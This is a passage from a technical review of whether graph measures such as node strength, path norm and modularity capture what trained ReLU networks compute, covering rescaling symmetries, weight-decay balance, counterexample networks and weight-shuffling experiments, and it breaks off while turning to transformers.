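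$$\frac{v_j}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c\sum_i w_i a_i + c\,b\Big) = v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_i a_i + b\Big),$$

which is what it contributed before. Nothing else in the network changes, so the output stays the same for every input. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) writes out this proof for a neuron in any hidden layer. Each hidden neuron can have its own factor.

The small network from the first section shows how much the measures can change. In the table, scaling $h_1$ by a factor of 10 changes its incoming weights to 20 and 5 and its outgoing weight to 0.1.

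| Quantity | Original | After rescaling $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| In-strength of $h_1$ | 2.5 | 25 |
| Out-strength of $h_1$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total strength of $h_1$ | 3.5 | 25.1 |
| Out-strength of $x_1$ | 1 | 19 |
| In-strength of $y$ | −1 | −1.9 |
| Layer fluctuation (total strength) | 1.75 | 12.55 |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Output for the input (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The other hidden neuron, $h_2$, has an in-strength of 2 and an out-strength of −2, so rescaling it by $c$ gives a total strength of $2c - 2/c$, which takes every real value as $c$ runs through the positive numbers. With $c \approx 2.2$, the total strength of $h_2$ is 3.5, the same as that of $h_1$, and layer fluctuation drops to zero. By La Malfa and colleagues' pruning rule, $h_2$ can therefore look dispensable or important without any change in what the network does.

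*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that relabelling hidden neurons, like rescaling, leaves the network's function unchanged. Unlike rescaling, relabelling only reorders the node strengths, so their distribution, average and fluctuation stay the same.

Other kinds of network have other symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many of them. A network with tanh activations has no rescaling symmetry, but because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the sign of all of a neuron's weights leaves the function unchanged. Under known conditions, this and relabelling neurons are the only changes to a tanh network's weights that preserve its function, so the function determines every neuron's absolute strength and only the signs can vary. Batch normalisation leaves strengths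 less determined, because it divides a neuron's pre-activations by their own spread. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 therefore has no effect on the function, even if the outgoing weights stay the same.

### How training narrows the freedom

A defender of node strength can reply that training does not pick at random among equivalent versions of a network. Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, prefers one of them. For a neuron whose incoming weights have length $\lVert w\rVert$ (the root of the sum of their squares) and whose outgoing weights have length $\lVert v\rVert$, rescaling by $c$ changes the penalty to

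$$c^2\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{c^2} \;\ge\; 2\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert.$$

The two sides are equal only when $c^2 = \lVert v\rVert/\lVert w\rVert$, which makes the two lengths equal. At a minimum, the incoming and outgoing lengths of every ReLU neuron must therefore be equal, because otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the function. *PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this result the Neural Balance Theorem. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the theorem also holds if the penalty leaves out the biases.

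In the small network, balancing changes the incoming weights of $h_1$ to 1.39 and 0.35 and its outgoing weight to 1.44. The total strengths of the two hidden neurons change from 3.5 and 0 to 3.18 and −0.92. The new values depend only on the function, so they are a better basis for comparing networks than the original ones. A researcher can do this rescaling after training, even if the training used no weight decay.

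Weight decay gradually balances each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. With a weight decay of $\lambda$, the gap between the squared lengths of a neuron's outgoing and incoming weight vectors shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time. If $\lambda$ is 0.0005 and the step size is 0.1, halving the gap takes about 6,900 steps, or 15 passes through MNIST in batches of 128 images. A network trained for less time keeps much of its initial imbalance.

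Without weight decay, gradient flow keeps the gap constant, a rule that came up earlier in connection with de Jong and colleagues' channels. The proof uses the rescaling symmetry itself. Since the loss $L$ does not depend on $c$, its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero, and at $c = 1$ this means

$$\sum_i w_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} + b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} - \sum_j v_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = 0.$$

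Gradient flow changes each weight at a rate of minus its derivative, so the left-hand side is minus half the rate of change of $\lVert w\rVert^2 + b^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2$. That quantity is therefore constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every hidden neuron of a fully connected ReLU network and concluded that a network with small starting weights stays nearly balanced.

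The rule removes the freedom to rescale even when the gap is not small. With He initialisation, a hidden neuron in a network with 784 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs starts with a squared incoming length of about 2 and a squared outgoing length of about 0.3, so its gap stays near 1.7. The rescaled neuron's gap, $c^2\lVert w\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2/c^2$, rises steadily from minus infinity to infinity as $c$ increases, so exactly one rescaled version of the trained neuron has the right gap. The learned function and the starting weights together therefore determine the scale, which makes strengths comparable between networks that started in the same way, but not necessarily between networks with different kinds of starting weights.

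Real training takes finite steps, which break the rule. For an active neuron with one incoming weight $w$ and one outgoing weight $v$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the gap $w^2 - v^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 g^2$, where $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the product $vw$. Small steps therefore always reduce the gap slightly. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes this violation as systematic. Zhao and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with large learning rates, the imbalance decreased exponentially. These results help the defender's case. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the rule is also exact only for activation functions with the rescaling property, but networks with other activations have no rescaling freedom to remove.

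### What balance does not settle

Balance equalises the lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. These lengths depend on squared weights, so balance does not determine the signed sums. A neuron with incoming weights 1 and −1 is balanced if its outgoing length is $\sqrt 2$, but its in-strength is zero.

Balance also doesn't determine how a computation is divided among neurons. One neuron with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. So do two neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, since each contributes $0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Both versions are balanced and have the same total weight decay penalty, 2. This ambiguity may be common, because Xu and colleagues found that weight decay makes many neurons converge on the same few directions (the same proportions between their incoming weights and bias).

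*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) describes an extreme case in which eight neurons learned to imitate a single target neuron. All eight started with the same direction and the same contribution to the output, and only the balance between their incoming and outgoing weights varied. When all eight had the same balance, they shared the task equally. When the squared length of one neuron's outgoing weights exceeded that of its incoming weights by 32, and the other seven had the opposite gap, that one neuron learned the whole task and the others' contributions vanished. Both networks learned the same function.

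In the second network, the gaps stay constant, so the seven useless neurons end with incoming weights of length $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, while the useful neuron's have a length of only about 0.18. For $d$ inputs, the sum of a neuron's absolute incoming weights is between 1 and $\sqrt{d}$ times their length, so with fewer than about 1,000 inputs the useful neuron must have the lowest absolute in-strength. Weight decay would eventually shrink the idle weights, and such large gaps are unusual, but the example shows that in-strength can rank neurons in reverse order of usefulness even after successful training.

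In the last hidden layer of a classifier, a neuron's out-strength can change without affecting the network's output probabilities. The output layer usually computes these probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to all ten of a hidden neuron's outgoing weights changes every score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same while the neuron's out-strength changes by ten times that number.

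Ordinary gradient descent with the standard cross-entropy loss leaves the out-strength of a neuron in the last hidden layer at its random starting value, whatever the step size. The rate at which the loss changes with a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. These rates add up to zero over the ten classes, so the changes to the neuron's outgoing weights at each training step also add up to zero. Adding weight decay can only shrink the out-strength towards zero. The Adam optimiser scales the change to each weight separately, so it can change the out-strength, but the out-strength still has no effect on the classifications.

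### Measures that survive rescaling

Another response is to choose measures that rescaling doesn't change. The simplest is the product of a neuron's in-strength and out-strength, in which the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. In the small network, the signed products are 2.5 for $h_1$ and −4 for $h_2$. Their sum, −1.5, is the network's output for the input (1, 1), which activates both neurons. The products of the absolute strengths are 2.5 and 8. De Jong and colleagues' nodal connectivity is such a product divided by layer totals. Rescaling $h_1$ by 10 lowers the nodal connectivity of $h_1$ from 0.13 to 0.04 and that of $h_2$ from 0.41 to 0.13, but doesn't change their ratio.

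In a deeper network, the product of a neuron's in-strength and out-strength is less robust. If a neuron in the layer below is rescaled by 10, the weight of its edge to the current neuron is divided by 10, which changes the current neuron's in-strength but not its out-strength. Multiplying the weights along each path from input to output avoids this problem, because rescaling a neuron by $c$ multiplies one edge of the path by $c$ and divides the next by $c$. The four path products in the small network are 2, 2, 0.5 and −6. The sum of their absolute values, called the path norm, is 10.5. With one hidden layer, the path norm equals the sum over hidden neurons of absolute in-strength times absolute out-strength, here 2.5 + 8.

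*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the path norm to networks with skip connections, biases and pooling, but not to attention layers. For a plain network without biases, the path norm can be computed by replacing each weight with its absolute value, feeding in an input of all ones and adding up the outputs. This takes one run of the network and avoids going through the paths one by one. ResNet-18 has on the order of $10^{53}$ paths, according to *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026).

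If no input changes by more than some amount, the output changes by at most that amount times the path norm. In the small network, changing both inputs by up to 0.1 can change the output by at most 1.05. The network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ has a path norm of 4, although its in-strengths are all zero. Its output can change by at most twice the largest change in an input, so the path norm is twice as large as needed, but it still distinguishes this network from one that always outputs zero.

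For large networks, the path norm can give limits that are far too loose to be useful. Gonon and colleagues used it to calculate an upper limit on how much worse a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet would do on new images than on its training images. The limit was about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the observed difference. A useful measure must be unchanged by rescaling, but this result shows that meeting that requirement isn't enough.

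Other measures have failed this requirement. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that rescaling undermined attempts to characterise trained networks by how flat the loss is around them, because it changes the apparent flatness without changing the function. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ordinary distance between two sets of weights has the same defect, since rescaling one set can make the distance arbitrarily large.

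### One set of strengths, many functions

None of these remedies helps when networks have the same strengths but compute different functions. The table defines three networks, each with four inputs and four hidden ReLU neurons. All biases are zero, and each hidden neuron connects to the output with weight 1.

| | Ring network | Pair network | Swapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_3)$ |
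| Second hidden neuron | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1)$ |
| Third hidden neuron | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_4)$ |
| Fourth hidden neuron | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_2)$ |
| Output for (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The ring network and the pair network have the same strengths, neuron by neuron, even when positive and negative weights are summed separately. In both, every hidden neuron has a positive in-strength of 1, a negative in-strength of 1 and an out-strength of 1. Every input has one outgoing weight of 1 and one of −1, and the output neuron has an in-strength of 4. The networks also have the same degrees, weight histogram, layer fluctuation and nodal connectivity, and both have a path norm of 8.

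The two networks nevertheless compute different functions. The pair network computes $|x_1 - x_2| + |x_3 - x_4|$, which is 0 for the input (1, 1, 0, 0). In the ring network, only the second neuron is active for this input, and the output is 1. Balancing doesn't distinguish the networks either, because every hidden neuron in both has a squared incoming length of 2 and a squared outgoing length of 1.

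A measure that depends on how the edges are arranged can distinguish the ring network from the pair network. Without the output neuron, the ring network's edges form a single ring through all eight vertices, and the pair network's edges form two separate halves. These are the two graphs used as examples for motifs and communities in the previous section, and they differ in both modularity and the number of bi-fans. In this case, community detection reveals a difference in computation that node strength does not.

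Community detection also cannot distinguish the swapped network from the pair network. The swapped network is the pair network with inputs 2 and 3 exchanged, so it computes $|x_1 - x_3| + |x_2 - x_4|$ and gives 2 for the input (1, 1, 0, 0), where the pair network gives 0. Without the names of the inputs, the two graphs are identical, so any measure that ignores the names of vertices must give both networks the same value. Such measures include modularity, motif counts, centralities and the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix.

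Unlike exchanging hidden neurons, exchanging inputs or outputs matters, because the task fixes what each input and output stands for. Suppose a ten-class digit classifier has an accuracy of 95%, and its output labels are shifted by one, so that the neuron for 0 now stands for 1, the neuron for 1 stands for 2, and so on. Every answer that was right is now wrong, so the accuracy is at most 5%, but the unlabelled graph is the same. A measure that ignores vertex labels therefore can't determine accuracy by itself, and can correlate with it only because people train networks towards the correct labels. A metanetwork can avoid this limit only if its input includes which vertex stands for which pixel and which class.

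### Counting what the strengths leave out

A count shows that the hand-built examples are typical. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 64 hidden neurons has 784 × 64 = 50,176 weights. It has only 784 + 64 = 848 strengths, each the sum of the weights at one pixel or hidden neuron. The pixel strengths and the hidden-neuron strengths add up to the same total, so one of the 848 follows from the others. The remaining 847 are about 1.7% of the number of weights.

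For any given set of strengths, the weights between the first 783 pixels and the first 63 neurons can take any values, because exactly one choice of the remaining weights, those of the last pixel and the last neuron, then gives the right sums. These 783 × 63 = 49,329 free choices are the other 98.3%. The smallest change that preserves every strength involves two pixels and two neurons. For example, adding 0.1 to the weights from pixel A to neuron 1 and from pixel B to neuron 2, and subtracting 0.1 from the weights from A to 2 and from B to 1, changes no strength.

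Keeping positive and negative strengths separate roughly doubles the count to 1,694 numbers, or 3.4% of the number of weights, if the sign of each edge is known. The first layer of the networks that Jankowski and colleagues studied has this shape. The share falls as layers get wider, and between two layers of 4,096 neurons, the signed sums amount to 0.05% of the number of weights.

Rescaling is a minor problem by comparison, because it gives each of the 64 hidden neurons only one free factor, in a network with 50,816 weights (including those to the ten outputs). Zhao and colleagues report that rescaling and relabelling neurons are the only ways to change the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer without changing its function, apart from special cases such as two neurons that switch on at exactly the same boundary. Nearly all other changes to the weights alter the function for at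 least some inputs, though possibly not for realistic ones.

One can also ask what a layer would do if its strengths were all that remained of it. Among all weight matrices with the same in-strengths and out-strengths, the one with the smallest sum of squares has the weights

$$\hat w_{ik} = \frac{s_{\mathrm{out},i}}{n} + \frac{s_{\mathrm{in},k}}{m} - \frac{T}{mn},$$

where $m$ is the number of pixels, $n$ the number of hidden neurons and $T$ the sum of all weights. With these weights, and without biases, the pre-activation of neuron $k$ is

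$$\hat z_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{\mathrm{out},i}\,a_i + \left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{in},k}}{m} - \frac{T}{mn}\right)\sum_i a_i.$$

This formula depends on the image only through its total brightness, $\sum_i a_i$, and a weighted brightness that is the same for every neuron. A network with the rebuilt layer would therefore give the same output for any two digit images that agree on both. In the ring and pair networks, all the signed strengths in the first layer are zero, so the rebuilt layer outputs zero for every input.

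Training could push a layer towards this simple form, which would make the strengths more informative than the count suggests. A researcher can check this by measuring the share of the weights' variance that $\hat w_{ik}$ accounts for. In a 784-by-64 layer of independent random weights, the expected share is 1.7%. Even a large change in node strengths can involve only a very small part of the variance of the weights. In the earlier example of coordinated shifts, the in-strengths became three times as spread out during training, but the share would rise only to about 2.7%.

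### Which questions strengths can answer

Node strengths do determine whether a neuron is connected at all. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a neuron contributes nothing if all its outgoing weights are zero, or if its incoming weights and bias are all zero. An absolute strength of zero means that all the weights in that direction are zero. This can be checked without data, and rescaling does not change it.

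Strengths can also limit a neuron's effect on the output. When all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and there are no biases, a neuron's response is at most its positive in-strength. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, removing a neuron therefore changes the output by at most its positive in-strength times the absolute value of its outgoing weight. For the small network, this limit is 2.5 for $h_1$ and 6 for $h_2$, and some input reaches each limit. Scores that use only incoming weights, like several of the pruning scores discussed earlier, don't provide this limit.

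The guarantee always holds, but the limit can be far above a neuron's typical response. For a neuron with 784 random incoming weights of standard deviation 0.05, the positive in-strength is about 16. The pre-activation for a typical MNIST image has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so the limit is about 34 times a typical response. A low limit would justify removing a neuron, but a high one doesn't show whether the neuron does anything useful on real images.

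Node strengths can also be used to study populations of networks, for example to test whether neurons become more unequal during training or whether accurate networks tend to have a certain pattern of strengths. The counterexamples do not rule out such tendencies, because training produces only a small fraction of all possible networks. They do mean that each tendency has to be established by experiment, for networks with the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights. Strengths alone cannot in general determine which inputs a neuron responds to, whether two neurons do the same job, or what function the network computes, because the ring and pair networks have identical strengths but differ in all three respects.

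## Which features of the wiring does accuracy depend on?

The ring and pair networks prove that node strengths do not determine a network's function in general, but not whether the accuracy of ordinary trained networks depends on strengths, degrees or some other feature of the wiring. To test this, an experimenter can change one feature of a trained network while keeping others fixed, then measure the accuracy again.

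Interventions of this kind are stronger evidence than differences between the distributions of accurate and inaccurate networks. Two groups of networks usually differ in several ways. In *Characterizing Learning Dynamics*, for example, the accuracy bins also differed in training time. An altered copy differs from the original network only in what the researcher changed. If accuracy stays high after a feature is scrambled, the network did not need that feature. A feature is not enough for accuracy if accuracy falls sharply while the feature stays intact.

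Interventions can also show that a description is misleading. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found almost no correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and the neuron's importance in one network. That network was trained without a weight penalty and had just enough neurons for its task, about 50. The correlation was higher in larger networks. Chen and colleagues cite an older study in which Morcos and colleagues switched off single neurons and found that a neuron's preference for one class did not predict how much it contributed.

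### An easy and a hard task

Jankowski and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) made the most direct test of graph measures. They trained networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons to tell two classes of images apart, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Training lasted at most ten passes through the data and stopped where test accuracy peaked. For each task, they trained 100 networks from different random starting weights, then altered the weights without retraining.

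They chose an easy and a hard pair of classes from each dataset using the structural similarity index, which compares the local brightness, contrast and patterns of two images. They used one minus this index as a distance. Among the digits, the easy pair was 0 and 7, at a distance of 0.87, and the hard pair was 7 and 9, at 0.71. The unaltered networks averaged 99.70% accuracy on the easy pair and 98.70% on the hard pair.

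For Fashion MNIST, Jankowski and colleagues name dress and pullover as the easy pair, and dress and trousers as the hard one. Dress and trousers are the closest pair in their plotted distances, at 0.74. Dress and pullover are at 0.97, but nine other pairs, including trousers and pullover, reach 0.99. They would therefore not select dress and pullover as the easy pair by their own rule, although it is still much easier than the hard pair by this measure.

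### What happens without the sizes of the weights

Two of the five probes were pruning, which removed the smallest weights first, and binarisation, which replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Networks for the easy task tolerated both fairly well. Networks for the hard task lost accuracy sooner under pruning, and binarisation reduced their accuracy to chance.

Jankowski and colleagues also combined the two probes, pruning some weights and then binarising the rest. As they pruned more weights, the accuracy of the hard-task networks suddenly recovered. At some levels of pruning, these networks were even more accurate than pruned networks that kept their exact weights.

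A neuron with incoming weights 0.9, 0.8, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1 shows how this can happen. If all its inputs are 1, its pre-activation is 1.3. Binarisation changes this to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the three small weights now count as much as the two large ones. Removing the small weights before binarising gives 2, which has the right sign.

The third probe added random noise, drawn uniformly between $-a$ and $a$, to every weight. This harmed ordinary networks, especially on the hard task, but a moderate amount improved the binarised ones. Jankowski and colleagues compare the effect to stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a system to detect a weak signal. They trace it to changes of sign among the smallest weights, which implies that the noise comes before binarisation. In that case a short calculation explains the gain. A weight $w$ smaller than $a$ in absolute value becomes +1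 with probability $(a+w)/2a$ and −1 otherwise, so its average value is

$$\frac{a+w}{2a} - \frac{a-w}{2a} = \frac{w}{a}.$$

With $a = 0.1$, a weight of 0.05 becomes +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. On average, the noise restores the differences in size that binarisation removes, and much of the randomness averages out in a neuron with hundreds of inputs.

The fourth probe flipped the signs of a chosen fraction of the weights, starting with the smallest. This too improved the binarised networks up to a point, probably because the flipped small weights cancelled some of the others. Jankowski and colleagues concluded from the noise and sign-flip results that signs matter most and exact values matter less. But both probes improved the networks by reducing the influence of small weights, so the results are also evidence that accuracy depends on the difference between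 large and small weights.

A further experiment in the revised paper supports this. It multiplied a fraction of the smallest weights by random numbers, some of them negative. Binarised hard-task networks improved when the smallest 70% of weights were multiplied in this way, but every kind of network failed quickly at 90%.

The revision also tested how simple a weight matrix can be. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each the product of one profile across the senders and one across the receivers. Keeping only the two strongest patterns in each layer was enough for high accuracy on the easy digit task, but the hard task needed more. In the first layer, two patterns take about 2 × (784 + 64) = 1,696 numbers, almost exactly as many as the layer's positive and negative strengths. Having too few numbers is therefore not why the strengths are inadequate for the easy task. The layer rebuilt from its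 strengths in the previous section also consists of two patterns, but one has the same values for every hidden neuron and the other has the same values for every pixel.

### Seven ways to shuffle a layer

The fifth probe addresses node strength directly. Jankowski and colleagues shuffled the trained weights in seven ways, each preserving different properties of the graph. The shuffled weights are a null model, like the randomised graphs used in counting motifs, but here the test is whether the network still works. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) uses a similar control for networks modelled on brain wiring, keeping every connection in place and permuting the weights among them.

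In the table, "degrees" means the number of positive edges and the number of negative edges each neuron has, and "strengths" means its positive strength and its negative strength. In the first layer, the senders are pixels and the receivers are hidden neurons.

| Scheme | Weights that trade places | Kept for each sender | Kept for each receiver | Each edge keeps its sign | Accuracy, easy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
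| A | Any two | Neither | Neither | No | Chance |
| B | Any two of the same sign | Degrees | Degrees | Yes | High |
| C | Two from the same sender | Degrees, strengths | Neither | No | Chance |
| D | Two into the same receiver | Neither | Degrees, strengths | No | Chance |
| E | Two from the same sender, same sign | Degrees, strengths | Degrees | Yes | High |
| F | Two into the same receiver, same sign | Degrees | Degrees, strengths | Yes | High |
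| G | Positive and negative edges, in balanced swaps | Degrees | Degrees | No | Chance |

The sign column is based on the algorithms in the revised paper. The table in the first version also lists A, C and D as preserving each edge's sign, but these schemes can swap positive and negative weights between edges.

Scheme D is the clearest test of whether accuracy depends on in-strength. It shuffles each receiving neuron's incoming weights among its connections, so the neuron's in-strength, absolute in-strength and disparity stay the same, as does the fluctuation of in-strength across the layer. In the five-neuron example, D could swap the weights 2 and 0.5 at $h_1$, and −1 and 3 at $h_2$. The in-strengths would remain 2.5 and 2, but the output for the input (1, 0) would change from 2 to −5.5. In the trained classifiers, D reduced accuracy to chance. Scheme C, which shuffles each sending neuron's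 outgoing weights, also reduced it to chance.

Jankowski and colleagues state that, for high accuracy, a scheme must preserve the positive and negative degrees and every edge must keep its own sign. The second condition guarantees the first, because a neuron's numbers of positive and negative edges cannot change if no edge changes sign. Scheme G shows that preserving the degrees alone is not enough. The three successful schemes all preserve the exact pattern of signs, meaning which pixel has a positive weight to which hidden neuron.

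Scheme B preserves this pattern but not the neurons' exact strengths, so the accuracy of the easy-task networks did not depend on those exact values. Scheme B still preserves strengths roughly, because a neuron with more positive edges tends to have a higher positive strength.

None of the seven schemes preserves the strengths of both senders and receivers at once. The experiment therefore shows that preserving strengths on one side is not enough to maintain accuracy, but it does not test preserving them on both. A further scheme could test this by repeatedly applying the four-weight change from the previous section, which preserves every neuron's strength. If accuracy fell to chance after many such changes, preserving ordinary strengths on both sides would also not be enough in these networks. A stricter version would also hold the positive and negative sums fixed separately.

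The good results also apply mainly to the easy task, since accuracy on the hard task dropped sharply even when every edge kept its sign. After B, E or F had reassigned the weights, pruning the smallest ones gradually restored accuracy on the easy task, while the hard-task networks went through an abrupt transition like the one after binarisation.

### Signs or the size of the change?

The successful schemes also change the weights less. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, the correlation between the original weights and the weights after scheme B is

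$$\rho = \frac{(\mathbb{E}|w|)^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64.$$

The correlation is about zero after scheme A, and roughly zero after C, D and G. By this measure, preserving the signs therefore keeps much of the original weights, while preserving the sizes and randomising the signs keeps nothing. This alone may explain some of the advantage of preserving signs.

A fair comparison would change the weights as much as scheme B does, but without favouring their signs. Adding independent noise with 1.2 times the standard deviation of the weights would do this, because it also gives a correlation of 0.64 between the original and changed weights. The noise experiment probably already covers this level. If ordinary easy-task networks were as accurate with this much noise as after scheme B, the sign pattern would matter only because keeping it preserves part of the weights.

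In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) altered the weights of a pruned residual network in many ways early in training, then trained each version on CIFAR-10. Larger changes to the weights tended to lower the final accuracy, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.73 at the two points in training that they examined. However, some changes of similar size led to quite different accuracies, as when they combined the signs of the weights from one point in training with the magnitudes from another.

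### Do the probes measure difficulty?

Jankowski and colleagues propose measuring a task's difficulty by how much accuracy a network loses when its weights are binarised or shuffled. They trained ten networks for each of the 45 pairs of digits and computed both losses, using scheme B for the shuffling. The two losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, so the measure doesn't depend much on which one is used. The correlation is weaker evidence that either loss measures difficulty, because both procedures keep the signs of the weights and discard their sizes.

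For the digits 1 and 7, at least, accuracy after binarisation reflects how much the images resemble each other rather than how often the network confuses them. Binarisation reduced accuracy on this pair to about 50%, which would make it one of the hardest tasks. But the unaltered networks were 99.49% accurate on it, and 25 of the other 44 pairs had lower accuracies in the results that Jankowski and colleagues plot. By structural similarity, 1 and 7 are among the four closest pairs.

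An altered network can score 50% and still hold information about the classes. In a task with two equally common classes, a network that gives every image the same answer scores 50%, even if its output is consistently higher for one class than for the other. Adjusting only the output threshold after each alteration would show whether the outputs have just shifted or no longer distinguish the classes.

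The standard deviation of the weights was a worse measure of task difficulty. It was smaller in easy-task networks than in hard-task networks for digits (roughly 0.05 to 0.07 overall), but larger for clothing (roughly 0.07 to 0.09). Unterthiner and colleagues could predict accuracy from weight statistics because they compared networks trained on the same dataset, whereas the networks here were trained on different tasks.

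### DistilBERT

Jankowski and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a language model with about 65 million parameters that had already been trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They altered one of six layers at a time: the layer that encodes word positions, two layers each in the first and last transformer blocks, and the output layer. They scored the model with F1, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

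Binarising an early layer lowered F1 sharply, while binarising a late layer lowered it only slightly, even after heavy pruning. Scheme B had almost no effect on the late layers and a smaller effect than binarisation on the early ones. The paper concludes that signs matter most in the deeper layers, which could therefore store each weight as a single bit without losing accuracy.

Scheme A's effect on DistilBERT complicates this conclusion. Scheme A destroys the pattern of signs and reduced the small classifiers to guessing, but DistilBERT still performed reasonably well when the researchers combined the scheme with pruning. They attribute this to residual connections, which let information bypass the scrambled weights. A layer that tolerates having its signs scrambled may contribute little to the task. Signs are important only in layers where A does much more damage than B, and deleting each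 layer's contribution entirely would show how much accuracy depends on that layer.

Reversing signs can also affect performance less than expected. As the researchers flipped more of the signs in the position layer, performance did not fall steadily. They suggest that later blocks undo a complete reversal. A simpler explanation may be that attention compares words partly by multiplying one position vector by another, so the minus signs cancel when every sign is flipped.

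### Other evidence on signs and magnitudes

Experiments that retrain the altered networks instead test whether signs are a good starting point for learning, and the results depend on the network. Frankle and colleagues took the signs that a pruned residual network had after 500 training steps and combined them with its starting magnitudes. Training from this combination worked no better than training from the original weights. Combining the starting signs with the magnitudes from step 500 worked substantially better. By step 2,000, signs and magnitudes were about equally useful, but neither was as good as both together.

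Their shuffling results agree better with those from the small classifiers. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed the benefit of the early training. Shuffling only among a neuron's incoming or outgoing weights was just as harmful, even though it preserves the neuron's strength on that side.

Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, attribute an earlier failure to preserve accuracy by keeping only the weights' signs to normalisation layers, which rescale activations using learned parameters. The scaling parameters start at 1 and almost always stay positive, so their signs contain almost no information, and resetting their values loses what the network learned. They changed the training so that the network no longer relied on these parameters. They could then transfer only the positions and signs of the surviving weights to a network with random magnitudes, which came close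 to the full network's accuracy after training. The method in *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) also helps sparse networks train from scratch, by making it easier for weights to change sign.

*Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020) trained networks only by flipping the signs of random weights, keeping their sizes fixed. This worked at least as well as ordinary training. According to the paper, one reason is that flipped signs can make some paths cancel others, which has the same effect as pruning them.

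*Sign Lock-In* (2026), however, found that ordinary training changes few signs in dense, convolutional and transformer networks, and that the trained signs look almost random. The magnitudes have more structure and are easier to compress. Scheme B can still succeed because a slight bias across many signs can be enough. If 55% of a neuron's 784 signs match a useful pattern, the matches outnumber the mismatches by about 78, whereas random signs would typically give a difference of about 28.

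*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the signs of activations, rather than of weights, in image classifiers whose activation functions preserve the sign of their input. Replacing the size of every activation with random noise barely affected residual networks, but flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to chance. The flips are unlikely to have done more damage simply because they changed the activations more. Randomly flipping 20% of signs leaves a correlation of 0.6 with the original activations, and random sizes would leave about 0.64 if the activations are roughly normal and the noise has the same distribution.

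## Does the approach carry over to transformers and large language models?

Most experiments so far have used small image classifiers, in which signals pass from each layer to the next. Large language models are transformers, in which signals take more complicated routes. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) shows that a transformer can still be drawn as a graph. However, sums of a transformer's weights mean much less than in a simple classifier.

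### What breaks in a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B. Every block of the model adds to this list twice:

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

Researchers call the running total $h$ the residual stream. Each step of this scheme causes a problem for graph measures.

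Attention makes the connections between tokens depend on the text. An attention head adds to token $t$ the sum

$$\sum_s \alpha_{ts}\, h_s W_V W_O,$$

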